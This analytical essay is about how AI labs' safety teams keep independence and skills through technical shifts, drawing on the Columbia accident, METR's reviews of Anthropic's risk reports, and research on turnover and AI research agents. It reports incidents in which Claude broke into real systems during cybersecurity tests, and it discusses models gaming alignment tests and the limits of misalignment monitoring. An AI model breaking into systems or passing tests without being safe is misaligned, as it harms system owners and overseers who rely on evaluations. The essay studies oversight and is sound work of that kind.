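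The Columbia accident alone can't show how often safety staff who lack independence fail, and the board knew the outcome when it judged NASA's decisions. The bank study is better evidence on frequency, while the Columbia findings explain in more detail how a safety organisation loses influence. Both support making safety staff independent, but not keeping them at a distance from the work they oversee.

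### Commercial pressure or outdated skill?

A safety team could become less effective after a technical shift even if its skills were up to date. Shifts tend to bring new products and competition, so labs lose more by delaying a release just as test results become less certain. On this view, better training for safety staff would not solve the problem, because outdated skills are not its cause.

AI labs are under plenty of commercial pressure. OpenAI is preparing to go public at a valuation of around $1 trillion, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has told staff to cut back on side projects and concentrate on the core business. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticized Anthropic to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. His complaints included the company's roughly $500 billion in computing deals and a revised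 scaling policy that dropped a commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if the company could not give enough assurance of safety.

Amodei defended the policy change as necessary flexibility and listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering biology requests very strictly. He also argued that Anthropic has more influence on the rest of the industry if it stays at the frontier. If he is right, commercial success helps safety. But this reasoning makes commercial pressure hard for a safety team to recognise, because a delay would also seem to reduce safety by weakening Anthropic's influence.

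Labs don't always give in to pressure. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their RL training to improve safety after the incidents of 2026. She also gives a reason to take the skill explanation seriously. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether a model that scores well on an alignment test was simply trained to pass it. A fully independent team would have the same problem.

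Evidence of four kinds would help to separate the explanations.

| What to examine | If outdated skill is the main cause | If commercial pressure is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Internal records from before a harmful release | Nobody had identified the danger | Someone had, and the company went ahead |
| Tests of the same model by skilled outsiders | They find dangers that are new to the staff | They mostly find what staff had already reported |
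| Standards for important and minor products | Equally strict | Looser when more money is at stake |
| What happens if the team gains a right to delay, but no training | Little changes | The team delays releases over concerns it already had |

These causes can also contribute to each other. Suppose a team asks in March for the computing power to build an agent test, the company refuses, and an agent causes harm in September. The September records will show that nobody had identified the danger, which looks like a lack of skill, and only the March request will show the pressure. An investigator therefore needs to see both the team's warnings and its unmet requests.

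On the public record, the explanations fit different cases. Superalignment's missing compute suggests a lack of power. In the incidents where models reached the open internet during tests, staff believed the tests were closed, which suggests a lack of knowledge or poor checking more than a lack of power. Almost all the records that could settle the remaining cases are inside the companies.

### What METR's reviews of Anthropic added

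An outside evaluator can supply some of the missing independence and also check the lab's skill. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight.

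Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. An outsider who read only that the risk was low would not know why, and the reason matters a great deal for the next shift. If alignment training keeps the risk low, a more capable model trained in the same way might also be safe, but if limited capability does, the reassurance weakens as capability grows.

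The reviewers also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

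An outside review can also lead a company to facts it had missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. Its staff had wrongly told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then found a fourth incident while gathering files that METR had requested, in a set of transcripts its earlier search had missed. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

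METR's access has since grown. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the October review, announced that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. Anthropic gave up its veto over what the team publishes but can require redactions in certain categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

More access has not led to more public evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible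 that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put the speed-up of research from AI at less than a factor of two in the public version of its report. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but it conveyed much more confidence than Anthropic had.

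*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The October review weakens the complaint about independence, since METR criticised Anthropic's methods when Anthropic could have blocked publication. The complaint about authority still stands. Unlike a bank examiner, whose orders are backed by law, METR can publish its disagreement but can't delay a model.

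## Keeping and retraining staff

Authority over releases does little good if nobody on the safety team understands a new technique well enough to test it. People learn a technique faster when they already know something close to it. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defines its title phrase as an organisation's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it, and argues that this ability depends largely on related knowledge the organisation already has. It cites an experiment in which students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they had already learned another language, Pascal.

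A safety team therefore needs some people who know a technique before it becomes important. Without them, the team may not understand the early results that should prompt it to start learning, and catching up later takes more work. Cohen and Levinthal call this "lockout" and think it can be permanent in a fast-moving field. Anthropic already employed interpretability researchers when its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped being informative, so it could look inside the model straight away.

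A safety team may need more than one expert in a new paradigm. Cohen and Levinthal describe "gatekeepers", who follow outside research and translate it for their colleagues. Relying on a gatekeeper works less well when technology changes quickly, because the gatekeeper can't tell who will need which piece of news, and colleagues with no background won't understand it. But a team whose members all know the same things will miss a lot of outside work, so ideally their knowledge overlaps only partly.

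It is unclear how much prior knowledge a team needs. Cohen and Levinthal tested their theory using data on how much firms spent on research, so their results don't show whether two specialists would be enough for a team of 40.

### The pivot penalty

Researchers usually lose impact when they move to a new subject. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured the loss in *The pivot penalty in research*, published in Nature, using about 26 million papers and well over a million US patents. For each paper, they compared the journals it cited with those its author had cited before:

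distance = 1 − cosine similarity.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two sets of proportions match, and the distance is one minus that similarity. If 80% of a researcher's earlier citations were to journal A and 20% to journal B, and a new paper splits its citations equally between the two, the distance is about 0.14. If the new paper cites neither journal, the distance is 1. The patent version uses technology classes instead of journals.

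Of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work, 7.4% were among the most cited 5% for their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it. Patents showed the same pattern, and the penalty for moving away from earlier work has grown over the past five decades.

Some people change subject because their old work is going badly, which could produce the same pattern. So Hill and colleagues looked at unexpected events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, that pushed researchers out of an area or pulled them into one. Papers on COVID were cited more than others, but the scientists who had moved furthest to write them still had less impact. A referee of an earlier version thought the benefits of pivoting were under-explored, raised other possible explanations, such as the timing of rewards, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields (*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the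 Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"*, 2025).

That last criticism matters for safety teams. An interpretability researcher who moved from image models to Transformers might have kept citing the same machine-learning conferences, so Hill and colleagues' measure would show a short move. Yet Wentworth thought Olah's team had to restart from almost nothing. Safety researchers' moves are probably short by this measure, but it may not capture what makes them hard.

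Members of a team that moves together keep their colleagues, computing power and access to unreleased models. These should help, but Hill and colleagues found a penalty across different levels of collaboration and funding, so resources alone probably won't remove it.

People who change fields may face a penalty partly because those who judge their work don't know them. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that people who apply for a PhD outside their old discipline already face a penalty at admission. Having a referee who publishes in the new discipline seems to reduce it by about three quarters, though the evidence is only suggestive. A safety team mostly reports to colleagues who already know it, so it may avoid this part of the penalty. But the students who changed discipline were also less likely to graduate, so other people's perceptions don't explain all of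 the difficulty.

More importantly, a safety team that keeps testing chat answers after its company has moved to agents may be doing work that no longer matters, whereas a scientist who ignored COVID could still do good work on other topics. The pivot penalty is a reason to allow time and money for the move, as Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had when they took up new problems, but a poor reason not to move.

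### Newcomers and leavers

Hiring new people is the obvious alternative to moving existing staff. March used a simulation to study how turnover affects an organisation's knowledge. The simulated world has 30 facts, each either plus or minus. Fifty people start with random beliefs about these facts, and the organisation's official beliefs start blank. In each round, people may adopt the official beliefs, which March calls socialisation. The organisation then revises these beliefs towards those of the members who are right more often than it is.

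Eventually everyone agrees, including about the things they have wrong, and then nobody is left to correct the errors. This is especially harmful if the world changes. March gave each fact a 2% chance of flipping in each round. Suppose an organisation was right about everything and then stopped learning. After n rounds, it would be right about a share of

(1 + 0.96ⁿ) ÷ 2,

which is 83% after 10 rounds and 56% after 50, little better than tossing a coin. When March replaced about 10% of the members each round, the official beliefs stayed moderately accurate.

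The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they helped because a few of them were right where everyone else was wrong. Moderate turnover raised the organisation's knowledge only when socialisation was fast. When it was slow, existing members still disagreed enough for the organisation to learn from them, and turnover reduced its knowledge. A safety team might therefore get some of the benefit of turnover without losing anyone, by asking new staff what looks wrong before they learn how the team does things. It would get much less from recruits who already think as the team does.

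March's simulation leaves out two large problems. Its organisation can always identify the members who are right more often, but a safety team may have no way to tell who is right just after a shift. People who leave a real team also take with them whatever nobody wrote down, whereas departures in the simulation remove nothing from the organisation's official beliefs.

Levitt and March explain that organisations leave much of their experience unwritten because recording it takes time and they decide that some of it won't matter later. Experienced staff can pass on what isn't written down in person, but this tends to fail when many newcomers arrive at once. Even knowledge that is kept is hard to retrieve if nobody has used it recently. A team that had filed away its RL methods in 2020 might have struggled to use them in 2024, even with good files.

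Studies of real organisations support both sides. Katz and Allen (1982) studied 50 research and development groups. Performance rose until members had worked together for about a year and a half on average, and had fallen noticeably by five years. Cohen and Levinthal cite Katz and Allen's finding that longer-established groups also communicated less with outsiders. That fits March's simulation, though Katz and Allen only observed the groups and could not assign people to them.

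In *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (2008), Ton and Huckman followed the stores of an American retail chain for 48 months. Higher turnover was associated with lower profit margins and worse customer service on average, but not in stores whose managers enforced standard procedures. Running a well-documented jailbreak test is somewhat like working in those stores, but judging whether the test is still valid is much less so. Written procedures therefore probably do less to preserve that skill when staff leave.

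A team is also less likely to lose knowledge that several people share. If 20% of staff leave each year and only one person knows why the team abandoned a method, the team has a 20% chance of losing that knowledge within a year. If three people know, the chance that all of them leave is 0.8%, assuming they leave independently. But people often leave together, as the group departures from OpenAI show.

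### Ways to get and keep skills

| Choice | Main cost | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain current staff | Lower output while they learn | Good evidence that long moves are costly, little on teams making short ones |
| Hire specialists | Pay, and time to learn how the company works | Moderate, from older studies of technical staff |
| Rotate staff through model development | Fewer people on current tests | Weak, mostly from the practice of successful firms |
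| Host outside fellows | Supervision, and access for people who may soon leave | Very weak |
| Record failed approaches | Writing time | Suggestive |

Cohen and Levinthal cite evidence that new technical staff can take a long time to integrate, particularly in product and process development, so hiring may be slower than it looks. A new specialist knows the technique but not which monitors cover which systems, or whom to ask. A lab could pair each specialist with a long-serving colleague, so that the specialist learns how the company works and the colleague learns the technique. This works only if the lab hires specialists before too many long-serving staff have left.

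The Japanese firms that Cohen and Levinthal describe often rotated research staff into marketing or manufacturing for several years, because brief exposure taught them too little. If shifts in AI come about once a year, a rotation that long would span several of them. A safety team would do better to keep one or two people working in model development at all times, with overlapping stays, than to send everyone on a short visit. For a team of 40, this would take at most 5% of its staff. People on rotation may come to share the model developers' view of what is safe, which is a reason for the safety team to keep control of their pay and promotion.

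Fellowships can bring in people with unfamiliar skills at low commitment, though the skills may leave with them. Chen Yueh-Han, for example, was in Anthropic's fellowship programme when writing *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) with a Berkeley researcher and an Anthropic employee. In the paper, AI agents looked for ways to train misbehaviour out of other models. Useful research by a fellow doesn't show that the company's own staff learned anything lasting from it.

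The same experiment offers some evidence for keeping records. Five AI agents worked in parallel and posted every result to a shared forum. On sycophancy, they closed 23.3% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. Without the forum, they closed 17.1%. This is weak evidence at best, because the researchers ran each condition only once and AI agents aren't people.

A useful record of a failed method has to explain why it failed, because the next shift may remove that reason. Telling an agent during training that cheating was acceptable would not have helped with the boat in CoastRunners, but it helps with language models. Chen and colleagues' agents had to describe each method before they saw its score, which stopped them from inventing a rationale afterwards. People could do the same, then add why they think the method failed.

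### What AI research agents change

Almost all the evidence on retraining comes from before AI could do much of the work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI's research organisation now logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June 2026 the agents' total was still below the people's. An Anthropic engineer described working competently on parts of the software they "would've been scared to touch" before. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that agents make it easier to enter an unfamiliar field by explaining it, finding the right papers and implementing its standard measures, though they help less in highly specialised fields.

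In a more direct test, Chen and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of misbehaviour to reduce, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. For seven of these, they also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so running five agents for 48 hours cost $960, less than one researcher's eight-hour day. These figures exclude the cost of the chips used for training.

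The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods while the people could not, and because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even so, it suggests that trying a new method now takes very little effort when a good benchmark exists. In the earlier example of two tests, the team began with 30% skill in the new one and needed six quarters to come out ahead. If agents let it begin with 50%, it would be ahead after two quarters. Easier switching weakens the competency trap, but it could make the failure trap worse, because a team can now abandon a method almost as easily as it adopted it.

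A paradigm shift tends to remove the condition that made this work. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures have no benchmarks for the agents to improve against. The researchers' ideas did not help the agents when a benchmark already existed, but *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people are still pivotal in creating benchmarks, particularly in coming up with the ideas for them. Both findings make sense if deciding what to measure is the scarce skill.

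Agents also tend to stay close to what researchers already know. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach from the dominant literature. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) found that AI-generated ideas were an average distance of 0.322 from the papers that prompted them, compared with 0.410 for later human papers. Researchers can push agents further from existing work. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the winning method did much better in open-ended audits of power seeking but worse in audits of sycophancy.

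The judgements that remain are hard to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 AISI paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, lists three: whether a test measures the danger people care about, how much several pieces of evidence add up to, and which lines of research deserve resources. Agents running on the same model may make the same mistake in 50 studies, and those studies together would look like strong evidence. Bowkis and colleagues also expect mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model being tested can read it.

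Staff who have just changed fields are poorly placed to catch such mistakes. *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026) found that researchers valued AI most outside their main field and were more critical of its limitations within it. After a shift, a whole safety team may be working outside its main field. So although agents let a team run experiments with fewer experts in a new technique, the team still needs some who can tell when the results are wrong.

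Those experts also need practice. Some Anthropic employees worry they are losing the deeper skills needed to write and critique code, because producing it has become so easy. A safety team could check for this loss of skill by planting a known flaw in an agent's experiment every few months and seeing whether anyone finds it. *Aligning Autoresearch* reports that current research agents are not good enough at locating such flaws.
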